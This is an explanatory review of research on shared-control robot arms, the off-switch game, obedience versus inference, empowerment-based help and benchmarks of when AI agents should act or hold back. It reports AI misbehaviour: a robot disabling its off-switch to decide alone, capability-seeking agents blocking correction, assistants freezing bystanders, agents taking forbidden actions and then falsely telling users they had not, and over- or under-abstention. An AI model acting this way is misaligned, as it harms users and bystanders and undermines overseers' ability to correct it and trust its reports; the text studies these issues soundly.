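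In half of the trials, the researchers told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot guessed whichever object was closer to the student's arm position, so it started with the wrong one and switched only once the student's arm was closer to the right one. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the student could reach through the interface.

The students tried two kinds of arbitration. In the timid mode, the robot's share rose with its confidence but levelled off before it took full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a shorter report of the same experiment, give the measure of confidence:

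confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance from the student's arm position to the predicted object, and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 50 cm and d is 20 cm, confidence is 0.6. This formula measures closeness to the object rather than evidence that the student wants it. If the robot wrongly predicts the near object, a student who reaches past it for the far one can make the robot more confident in that prediction.

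| Target | Robot's guess | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | Right | About the same | Evenly split |
| Easy to reach | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard to reach | Right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Hard to reach | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong guesses added 30.1 seconds, and across all trials the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one. This comparison is unfair to the aggressive mode because the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and colleagues calculate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases.

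These two figures imply that aggressive help saved roughly 9 seconds when the guess was right and lost about 48 when it was wrong. Under the threshold rule for acting, the robot should therefore take over only if its guess is at least 84% likely to be right. The threshold would differ for another robot or task, and eight people are too few to estimate it precisely even for this one. But the imbalance is plausible, because a right guess only shortens a movement the user was already making, while a wrong one moves the arm away from the target and makes her bring it back.

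Students generally preferred the faster mode, with a correlation of 0.66 between time difference and strength of preference. But when the target was easy and the robot guessed right, some preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering, which may happen when the robot does exactly what the user was about to do.

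After seeing the robot make a mistake, students told Dragan and Srinivasa that they didn't trust the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. A robot that is right 90% of the time might therefore save time on average, but its user might still have to watch every movement in case it is wrong.

Users can help the robot guess more accurately, which would make aggressive help safer. Dragan and colleagues trained four other novices to make their targets obvious by showing them the robot's current guess and its probability. The novices learned to exaggerate their movements to the left or right. On a scale from −1 for a confident wrong prediction to 1 for a confident right one, the average score rose only from 0.19 to 0.27. With four more people and a simulated robot whose arm moved like a human one, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.42. People seem to understand quickly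 what the robot needs, but HERB's arm couldn't easily make the movements they had in mind.

### Help before the goal is clear

A blending robot that waits for confidence gives little help while several goals are still likely. Javdani and colleagues' robot instead uses QMDP, which weighs each action's value over all the goals. If two cups stand side by side some distance ahead, moving forward brings the arm closer to both, so the robot moves forward even when both are equally likely to be the user's goal. Once the arm is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the robot's help then increases with its confidence, much as in blending.

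The same reasoning applies to the different ways of grasping an object. A cup may have a dozen good grasps, and the user probably doesn't mind which one the robot uses. So the robot scores each position by the grasp that is easiest to reach from there, and turns its hand to suit that grasp as one cup becomes much more likely than the others to be the one the user wants.

Javdani and colleagues compared this robot with a predict-then-blend robot in a grasping study with ten people. With hedged help, people finished significantly faster and used the controls less. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer the blending robot, although that preference wasn't significant. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they gave up some control.

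One possible reason is that the hedging robot moves the arm even when the user does nothing. It plans as if she were about to let go of the controls and leave it to finish alone. This simplification saves computing time, but it treats her steering only as a clue to her goal, not as something she might want to keep doing. Javdani and colleagues' general model can include a penalty for departing from the user's command, which would make the robot more reluctant to override her. Setting that penalty correctly requires someone to find out how much she values being in control.

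In a larger study, Javdani and colleagues (2018) compared four methods in a feeding task with 23 people. Because the predict-then-act method waits until it is confident about the person's goal, it helped only 31% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold. Pieces of food on a plate lie close together, so the robot probably can't tell much from a person's first movements about which piece they want.

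These results strongly support hedging as a way to save time and effort. They are weaker evidence about what users want, because the preference for blending in the grasping study could be due to chance. Still, people did not prefer the hedging robot, even though it was clearly faster.

### Losing control to a robot that is right

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested whether people dislike losing control to a robot even when it is right. They gave the robot the correct goal from the start, so a wrong guess could not explain any dislike of its help. *Sense of agency* is a person's feeling that her own actions are causing what happens.

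In the first part of the study, 24 people steered an arm toward a can with a joystick while the researchers set the robot's share of control. Blending affected only the arm's direction. The joystick still set the speed, except very close to the target, so even when the robot's share was 1, the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick. Afterwards, participants rated statements about the arm, including one that it had moved "as if it was obeying my will".

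The larger the robot's share of control, the less agency people felt, even though the arm went where they wanted and stopped when they did. Most of the drop came in the middle of the range, and agency differed little among the lowest shares or among the highest. Across all the trials, a stronger feeling of agency went with a longer, less efficient path, with a correlation of 0.52. A larger share for the robot both shortened the path and reduced the feeling of agency, so the correlation doesn't mean that inefficiency is pleasant. In some trials, the robot had a large share and the path was nearly ideal, but the person's agency rating stayed above neutral.

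Participants could usually tell two shares of control apart if they differed by 0.2 or more, but most missed a difference of 0.1. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate the user's loss of agency from the angle between her push and the arm's actual movement. Suppose she pushes forward and the robot steers sideways at the same speed. The arm then moves about 6 degrees away from the direction of her push if the robot's share is 0.1, 45 degrees if it is 0.5 and 76 degrees if it is 0.8. A robot could limit this angle while she steers, without asking her how she feels.

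In the second part, people chose the robot's share with a dial. In 54% of trials the average share was around 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was around 0. This is weak evidence that people like an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 and in two thirds of trials the participant didn't move it during the task. The researchers had also told participants that speed didn't matter. Still, people let the robot do all the steering about four times as often as they did it all themselves, so some were happy to give up control when they could take it back.

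Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, tested a robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. Most of them couldn't grasp any of the test objects without help from the robot or another person. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, who used the arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. One group steered the arm by hand. The other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it automatically, so the robot didn't have to infer the user's goal.

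The automatic group needed far fewer commands. It was also faster with objects on a shelf near the floor, but not with those at counter height, according to the *Clinical Activities* page of UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab. The manual group improved with practice, and by the end of the study both groups took about the same time.

Less effort did not make people more satisfied. In an earlier report of the trial, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues measured satisfaction on a scale from −3 to 3. The automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. With ten people, the difference is too small to tell which mode is better, and the automatic group scored slightly higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. But given how much effort the automatic mode saved, one would have expected that group to score clearly higher overall.

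The report also suggests that people forgive their own difficulties more easily than the robot's. Participants who had to give more commands were much less satisfied in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90), but the link was weak in the manual group (−0.30). In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they steered by hand. A correlation within half of a ten-person study can depend on one or two people, so the suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis that needs a larger test.

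### A robot with a tenth of the control

If people dislike being overruled, a robot could keep its share small even when it is confident. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that gives no help until one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then sets a to 0.1. The user's command counts nine times as much as the robot's, so she can always override it. In the vase example, the arm would pass safely 16 cm to the left, close to where she was steering. Most of Collier and colleagues' participants missed a difference at least as large as 0.1, but the two robots are too different to assume that people wouldn't notice a share of that size.

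The robot has no fixed list of goals. A language model looks at a description of the scene and what the user has done so far, and proposes likely goals such as opening the oven. The robot then compares the user's push with the movement that would serve each goal:

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β × (cosine of the angle between them + 1))

The cosine is 1 if she pushes exactly along that movement, 0 if at right angles to it and −1 if the opposite way. Suppose β is 1, two goals are equally likely, and she pushes straight along the path to the first and at right angles to the path to the second. Each update multiplies the odds of the first goal by 2.7, so its probability rises to 73% and then to 88%, when the robot starts to help.

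Two safeguards limit the harm from a wrong guess. First, the robot caps each goal's probability at 95%. In the same example, the user could reverse a guess at that cap by pushing in the new direction for three updates, compared with seven if the robot had reached 99.9%. Second, if her push points away from the movements for all the proposed goals, the robot gives her full control. Situational Confidence Assistance does the same when no known goal fits.

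Twelve people from a university campus tried this robot, steering without help, and two other recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS blends the user's commands with those of a large pretrained model that controls robots. CASPER infers what the user wants and then carries out the whole action automatically. On tasks that the researchers had prepared all three systems for, this robot succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS and CASPER. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred it, and the twelfth preferred steering alone.

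Participants said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal. The complaint about SAPS is more surprising because users had stated their goal out loud. SAPS may have resisted them because its way of moving the arm to that goal differed from theirs. Eight of the twelve participants ranked SAPS last.

With the new robot, tasks took about as long and succeeded about as often as when people steered alone, but people spent less of that time at the controls. The robot started with no skills for unfamiliar tasks, so people had to show it what to do the first time. By the third attempt, it succeeded every time, compared with about 67% for SAPS. That comparison is biased in the new robot's favor because participants repeated those tasks only with it and had more practice by then.

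### When speed and preference part

Users usually prefer the faster arbitration rule when the robot makes a large difference. The students in Dragan and colleagues' study liked aggressive help when the target was hard to reach and the guess was right, and disliked it when the guess was wrong. CASPER's wrong guesses also made it slow and annoying. In such cases, a designer who measures only time will probably choose the rule that users prefer.

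When the user could manage fairly well without help, saving a few seconds on an easy grasp may not make up for the feeling that someone else is moving the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that a difference in task difficulty explains why Kim and colleagues' participants didn't favour the automatic mode while people in another study preferred aggressive help. This is plausible, but Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction once for the whole trial, so nobody can check whether their participants liked the automatic mode better for the objects near the floor.

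The user's effort and control are also separate, although a robot that takes over changes both. Fu and colleagues' robot reduced the work of steering and let the user overrule it. People liked it, though they didn't finish sooner. Javdani and colleagues' hedging robot also reduced the work, but people felt less in control of it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the robots and tasks differed in many other ways. A direct test would keep the robot's guesses the same and vary only how easily the user can override them.

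Most of this evidence comes from people who don't need a robot arm. Dragan and colleagues tested students, and Fu and colleagues' participants averaged 22 years old. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. The difference could go either way. Someone who tires after a few minutes with a joystick may gladly give up control to save effort, while someone who depends on carers for most things may value steering her own fork more than a student does.

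In the few studies with disabled users, participants tended to prefer more control. Besides Kim and colleagues' trial, Collier and colleagues cite a 2020 study of robot-assisted feeding in which people with mobility impairments tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control. They also cite an experiment in which users adjusted the arbitration rule themselves. Even after trying the best available setting, those users chose ones that performed worse.

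## Limiting the damage of a wrong guess

Fu and colleagues' robot arm does little harm when it guesses wrong, because its user keeps nine tenths of the control. An assistant that works on its own needs other safeguards. Two that don't require a correct guess are letting the user stop it before it acts and helping in ways that leave her free to do whatever she turns out to want.

### Letting the user say no

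*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good its plan is for her. She knows whether the plan is good. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0 to her.

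This game applies to the helper that saw the fork come out of the drawer. The helper is 76.6% sure that the person is setting the table, and fetching the plates is worth 10 if it is right and −15 if it is wrong. Her veto works like her answer to a question that carries no penalty for asking, so waiting for it prevents 3.51 of expected harm and raises the expected value from 4.15 to 7.66.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the helper becomes more certain, and it can turn into a loss if the user makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7.66 − 11.17 × e, so acting at once is better if she errs more than 31% of the time.

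| Probability that the guess is right | Gain from waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | 3.51 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 1.5% |

Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the last row of the table is worrying, because a robot with a misspecified model can be 99% sure of a wrong goal and then have almost no reason to wait for the person who could correct it.

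The researchers' model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so it is more forgiving than this one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the researchers' assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs are typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot does under any such assumptions and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

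A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it could learn about her goal another way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

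The game also assumes that the person considers each plan. If she approves everything without reading it, her approval carries no information, and waiting is worth the same as acting at once. The approvals that Muse and dots need for purchases have the same weakness, but a rule makes these agents wait even when they are certain, which the robot in the game has no reason to do.

### Obeying an order or inferring what is behind it

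A robot that always obeys is safe in one sense, but it also carries out the user's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The user usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely (a Boltzmann model). The robot learns her preferences from her orders.

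If a robot's model of the person giving it orders is correct, the best policy based on inference provably never does worse on average than obedience, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. Suppose someone who prefers decaf in the evening presses the wrong button one evening in five. An obedient coffee machine makes the wrong coffee on those evenings, while one that has learned the person's preference makes decaf every time. In the long run, the gain is larger for people who make more mistakes, although the robot needs more orders to learn what they want.

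This result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the machine describes coffee only by taste. She normally orders the tastiest one, but asks for decaf the night before an early start. The machine can't represent caffeine, so it treats the order as a mistake and makes the tastiest coffee, which keeps her awake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than purely obedient ones. Giving a robot too many possible reasons for an order is therefore safer than giving it too few.

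A wrong estimate of how often a person errs matters less, at least for a robot that picks the preferences that make her orders most likely. Changing β, the parameter for that estimate, makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker but leaves their ranking the same, so the robot does the same thing. A robot that also uses a prior doesn't have this protection.

The simpler robot can also check whether its model is missing something. Almost any single order fits some set of preferences, so a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always follow it. If it would often have refused, its model is probably too narrow. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders while it ran this check, and keep obeying if the check failed. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

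The proofs and simulations treat each order as a separate problem and count only outcomes. They leave out the value of being obeyed, which mattered to many people who shared control of a robot arm, so the researchers' advice to err on the side of obedience, at least for now, seems stronger than their results suggest.

### When a correction doesn't get through

Yielding to the user doesn't help if the assistant misreads her correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* works through such a case. Two blocks are stacked, and a person and a robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

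Suppose she wants A. A block at the side is the only sensible first move for A, but it is also one of two equally good moves for B. If the robot assumes that she ignores it when she chooses, seeing this block can at most double the odds of A. If b is the prior probability of A, the posterior can't exceed

2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2, the limit is 0.33, so the robot still rates B as more likely, puts its own block on top and completes B. If she starts on top instead, the robot treats this as proof of B and adds a block at the side. She gets the wrong shape either way, and the same happens with any prior below one third. It doesn't help if the robot assumes she never makes a mistake.

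In the paper's solution, the robot treats her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wants B would start on top, so a block at the side must mean A. If she is perfectly rational, that one block raises the probability of A to 1 from any prior above zero. The paper proves that this strategy is the best possible if every goal has moves that identify it and she loses nothing by using them. In such cases, the program is also fast enough to run while the robot is helping.

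These are demanding conditions, and the paper reports no test with people. The new robot could also do worse than the older kind with someone who isn't trying to signal. Suppose 20% of people want A and 80% want B. If nobody signals, half of those who want B will start at the side, and the new robot will misunderstand them and build the wrong shape for 40% of people. If everyone signals, it makes no mistakes. The older robot fails the 20% who want A whether or not people signal. In this example, the new robot is better only if more than half of people signal.

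The paper argues that its robot at least responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This helps someone who works beside the robot every day and can learn how it interprets her actions, but not someone whose email is read by an AI assistant.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can also try to help without knowing what a person wants, by increasing her *empowerment*, which is her ability to influence future states through her actions. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach in a given number of steps. Someone who can reach eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If boxes block all but two of the rooms, she has 1 bit, and a robot that clears the boxes restores the other 2 bits without knowing where she is going. When results are uncertain, empowerment is the largest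 possible mutual information between her actions and the resulting state.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so a robot doesn't need to open all four. It should open the doors that add places she can reach.

They compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid. Blocks trapped a person in the centre, and the robot could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials for each approach. The average number of steps leaves out the trials in which she never reached her goal.

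| Helper | Person reached her goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two goals, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two goals, true one possibly missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, any square possible | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference usually failed because the robot moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence, so neither did anything useful before time ran out. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away. But with a short, correct list of goals, inference was nearly twice as fast. And when the person started in a corner, even the worse versions succeeded at least 90% of the time.

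Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues used. The players shared the controls with a program that couldn't see the landing site. One version of the program was trained with a bonus for keeping the lander easy to control, estimated from how widely the lander's position varied after random actions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% without the bonus. They also said that this version made parts of the task easier. Because the program also learned from successful landings, the result is evidence that empowerment can improve an assistant, but it doesn't show that empowerment can replace every other objective.

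When the researchers made the bonus too large, the program overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can go anywhere until it touches down. A kitchen robot that protected every option would have the same problem, since it would never let anyone break an egg.

### Options that people use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, partly address this problem with *effective empowerment*. It measures how much influence a person's actions have given how she actually behaves, rather than how much they could have. Neural networks estimate this by learning how much better they can predict the future when they know what she has just done. The researchers prove that, for a robot that looks far enough ahead,

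√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here β is the usual measure of how reliably she picks good actions, and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of the average reward. But the average is over people whose wants are spread evenly across all possible states, and hardly anyone wants most of the possible states of a kitchen.

In three simulated Overcooked kitchens with simulated people, this method beat the others. In one kitchen, it scored 91.3, compared with 39.2 for a robot that inferred rewards and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. But a robot that moved at random scored 69.3 there, and the reward-inferring robot at best roughly matched random movement in the other two kitchens. The comparison shows that the new method works better than the old version of empowerment, but gives little evidence of how it compares with good inference.

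Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. Having a child limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The trained assistant completes only what is obvious and leaves the decisions to the programmer. In a double-blind test with 18 people, participants preferred it to an assistant that made more suggestions. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions (about 17 of 208 per person), compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's (about 21 of 333). The trained assistant therefore supplied slightly fewer useful suggestions but gave each person about 125 fewer to deal with. However, the assistant still has to predict what the programmer will type next, which is close to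 the inference that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

Speed is a more general weakness. In Puig and colleagues' tests, the helper that ignored the person's actions saved her little time. Du and colleagues' trapped person needed someone to move the blocks, but someone laying a table can already reach every cupboard, so giving her more options doesn't get the table laid any faster.

### Waiting to learn the goal

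Letting the user correct an assistant helps only if the damage is reversible. In an example from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a factory robot with a badly specified goal breaks expensive equipment, and correcting the goal afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe a game in which a robot starts work before it knows a person's goal. It learns nothing about the goal until she tells it exactly what she wants, at a time it can't influence. They prove that the robot's best strategy is to maximise the sum of the reward it can expect before she tells it and the average value, over all possible goals, of the best it can do afterwards.

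Suppose a robot is waiting to hear whether someone wants an omelette or boiled eggs. If it beats the eggs now, an omelette will be worth 10 to her, but boiled eggs will be impossible. If it only gets out the pans, either meal will be worth 8. It should leave the eggs whole unless the probability that she wants an omelette is above 80%. Unlike empowerment, this rule gives no weight to options she certainly won't want. The more slowly the robot expects to learn the goal, the more weight it should give to being useful in the meantime.

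In one study, researchers tested a robot that was penalized for changing its ability to do 20 randomly chosen tasks. After ten steps, they revealed its goal, which was one of 1,000 random goals. In a grid where a careless robot could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, the penalized robot did better than one without the penalty for 78% of the goals. In another grid, where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better for only 49%. The researchers don't know why the results differ.

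This game protects the robot's options, which are not always the same as the user's. Turner and colleagues warn that a robot that tries to stay capable of many things may prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

### Whose options

An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for everyone else to meet, even if the assistant doesn't know they exist.

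The researchers generated 400 random layouts of a 5 by 5 grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, which moved when they reached it. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help her reach her goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant, with 100 layouts in each row.

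| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants hindered the bystander in several ways. One stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the trial. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the one trained on the user's goal did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. The one trained on empowerment had less reason to, perhaps because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

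The difference between the two objectives was significant only in the last two rows. The paper calls the second objective goal inference, but according to its appendix, this assistant could observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses probably don't explain the harm. The percentages also count any loss of empowerment, however small. Still, the results are a useful warning that an assistant can harm the rest of the household even when it is right about what its user wants.

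Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goal less often. The researchers weighted both people equally, but say no weighting is obviously correct. The assistant would also need information about what each bystander can do, which would be hard to get when the bystander is a guest.

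## How well language models judge when help is wanted

Before an assistant acts on a guess about someone's goal, it has to judge whether that person wants help. In many recent systems, a language model makes this judgement from a log of screen activity, messages or sensor readings. To test a model, researchers show it part of a log and ask whether it would step in and what help it would give. They then compare its answer with the help people accepted or with what those people did next.

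The model can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is an offer the person doesn't want, and a *missed need* is a moment when she wants help and gets none. *Precision* is the share of offers that she wants, and *recall* is the share of her needs that the assistant responds to. An assistant that offers help all the time has perfect recall but usually poor precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

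F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Why most offers can be unwanted

One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds whether to offer help, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* That makes 1,920 checks in an eight-hour day. Suppose the user would welcome help at 20 of them. A good detector might recognise 90% of those moments and stay silent at 95% of the others. It then makes 18 welcome offers and 95 unwanted ones, so its precision is

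18 / (18 + 95) = 0.16

The user gets an offer of help about every four minutes and doesn't want 84% of them. She wants help so rarely that a detector can catch most of those moments, have a low false-alarm rate, and still make more unwanted offers than welcome ones. For half of its offers to be welcome, the detector would have to raise a false alarm at fewer than 1% of the moments when she doesn't want help. When 84% of offers are unwanted, the threshold rule for acting justifies making them only if the harm of an unwanted offer is less than about a fifth of the benefit of a welcome one.

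A benchmark can hide this problem if it includes too many moments when help is needed. If help were needed in half the test moments, the same detector would have 95% precision.

### Offers on a computer screen

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for how well models judge when help is wanted, with 6,790 events for training and 233 for testing. Each event is a short description of something a person does on a computer, such as opening a file in a code editor. Some of the activity is real and some is simulated. After each event, the model either suggests a task or does nothing.

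Many different suggestions could be useful at the same moment, so a second model judges whether a person would accept each one. It was trained on 1,640 human labels and agreed with people on about 92% of another 120. If its errors are spread evenly, a perfect assistant would score only about 92%.

Lu and colleagues' best model, which they trained for the task, reached an F1 of 66.5%. Liu and colleagues later ran newer models on the same test, both alone and with a small program that controls when the model is called and points it to the relevant files or applications.

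| Model | Precision alone | Recall alone | F1 alone | F1 with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.7% | 85.9% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 97.7% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1% | 99.1% | 26.1% | 72.1% |

GPT-5.4 missed almost nothing, but the judge rejected 41% of its suggestions. The one-point difference between the top two models is too small to mean much, given 233 events and a judge that makes mistakes. None of these models is its maker's latest.

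*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used real activity instead. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot every second, which produced over 500 hours of recordings divided into 28,528 events. In 25.3% of the events, the person was using an AI tool such as a chatbot. *ProAgentBench* treats these as the moments when the person needed help, and tests whether models can predict them from the previous five minutes of activity.

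Without special training, the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time, with a precision of 60.8% and a recall of 81.1%. Given those figures, the person must have turned to AI in about half of the test moments. A program that always offered help would therefore have had an F1 of 66.7%, close to DeepSeek's 69.5%. In the recordings, the rate was 25.3%, at which DeepSeek's precision would fall to about 34%. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers deliberately chose moments without AI use that looked like moments with it, and ordinary ones may be easier to tell apart.

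Training on 741 examples of real behaviour raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while training on the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI in bursts, whereas a language model asked to imitate them spread its use more evenly.

Opening a chatbot is better evidence of a need than a simulated label, since a real person chose to do it. But it doesn't show that she wanted an assistant to speak first, and it leaves out the times when she asked a colleague or didn't realise she needed help. If an assistant pointed out a mistake she had missed, that would count as a false alarm.

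### Timing without a language model

Liu and colleagues' program is a small neural network that represents activity as a graph. It links each event to the files, applications and searches involved, so that repeated edits to one file are connected. It uses this graph to estimate the probability that the person needs help now.

The graph program scored an AUC of 0.738 at detecting when help is needed, and the best language model scored 0.668. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment when help is needed than to a random moment when it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The graph program took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 to 79 for language models that answered only yes or no.

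This is good evidence that an assistant can decide when to speak without constantly running a language model. It's weaker evidence that language models are bad at timing, because the models compared were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The strongest models were included only in the test of complete suggestions.

Timing also accounts for little of the improvement in the table. When the researchers called the language model at every event but still told it which files were relevant, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. At its usual threshold, the program called the language model at about 81% of test events, although only about 24% strictly required a suggestion. At many of the others, the benchmark accepts either a suggestion or silence, so making too many suggestions lowers the score only a little.

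The share of events that need help also depends on which labels are used. For the test events, it is about 24% according to the benchmark's own annotations and 34% according to the learned judge. For the training events, it is 88% according to the original labels and 55% according to the judge. A program trained on the original labels learns to predict that people nearly always want help. The graph program's probabilities differed from the judge's labels by an average of 34 percentage points, and by 23 after a correction. That makes them too inaccurate for an assistant to use in weighing the benefit of an offer against the harm of an interruption.

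### Needs the user left out

Users also leave things out of their requests. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether agents notice, using 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each request omits several needs, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session. The agent can meet a hidden need unprompted or ask about it, and if it does neither, the user eventually tells it. The score is

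proactivity = (needs met unprompted + needs found by asking) / all hidden needs

GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% for proactivity, Claude Opus 4.6 65.5% and Kimi K2.5 43.1%. Scores for the finished work were much closer, at 65.6% for GPT-5.4 and 61.6% for Kimi. Someone who saw only the finished work would not know how much more Kimi's user had to explain. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, the proactivity score fell by an average of 9.5 points and the score for the work by only 2.5.

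The tasks come from experts' real working routines, which makes the hidden needs plausible. But the proactivity score measures only recall, not precision. An agent that met all three of a user's hidden needs but also did seven things she didn't want would score 100%.

GPT-5.4 came first for proactivity, but it also simulated the users and graded part of the work. Experts and other models checked a sample of its judgements and disagreed with fewer than 4% of them, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lead. Those checks can't show whether real users would behave like the simulated ones.

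### Recognising when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. The agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and, in the second, refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses scores at most 25%.

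Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini was much better at acting (90.5%) than at holding back (65.4%), while Claude was the only model better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

How well a model did a task barely predicted whether it would recognise when not to act on the paired task. Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something, such as deleting a file, than when the user only wanted information.

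When agents should have held back, they went ahead in 19.7% of runs and stopped without explaining why in 17.8%. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then told the user they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already shown the problem to the agent.

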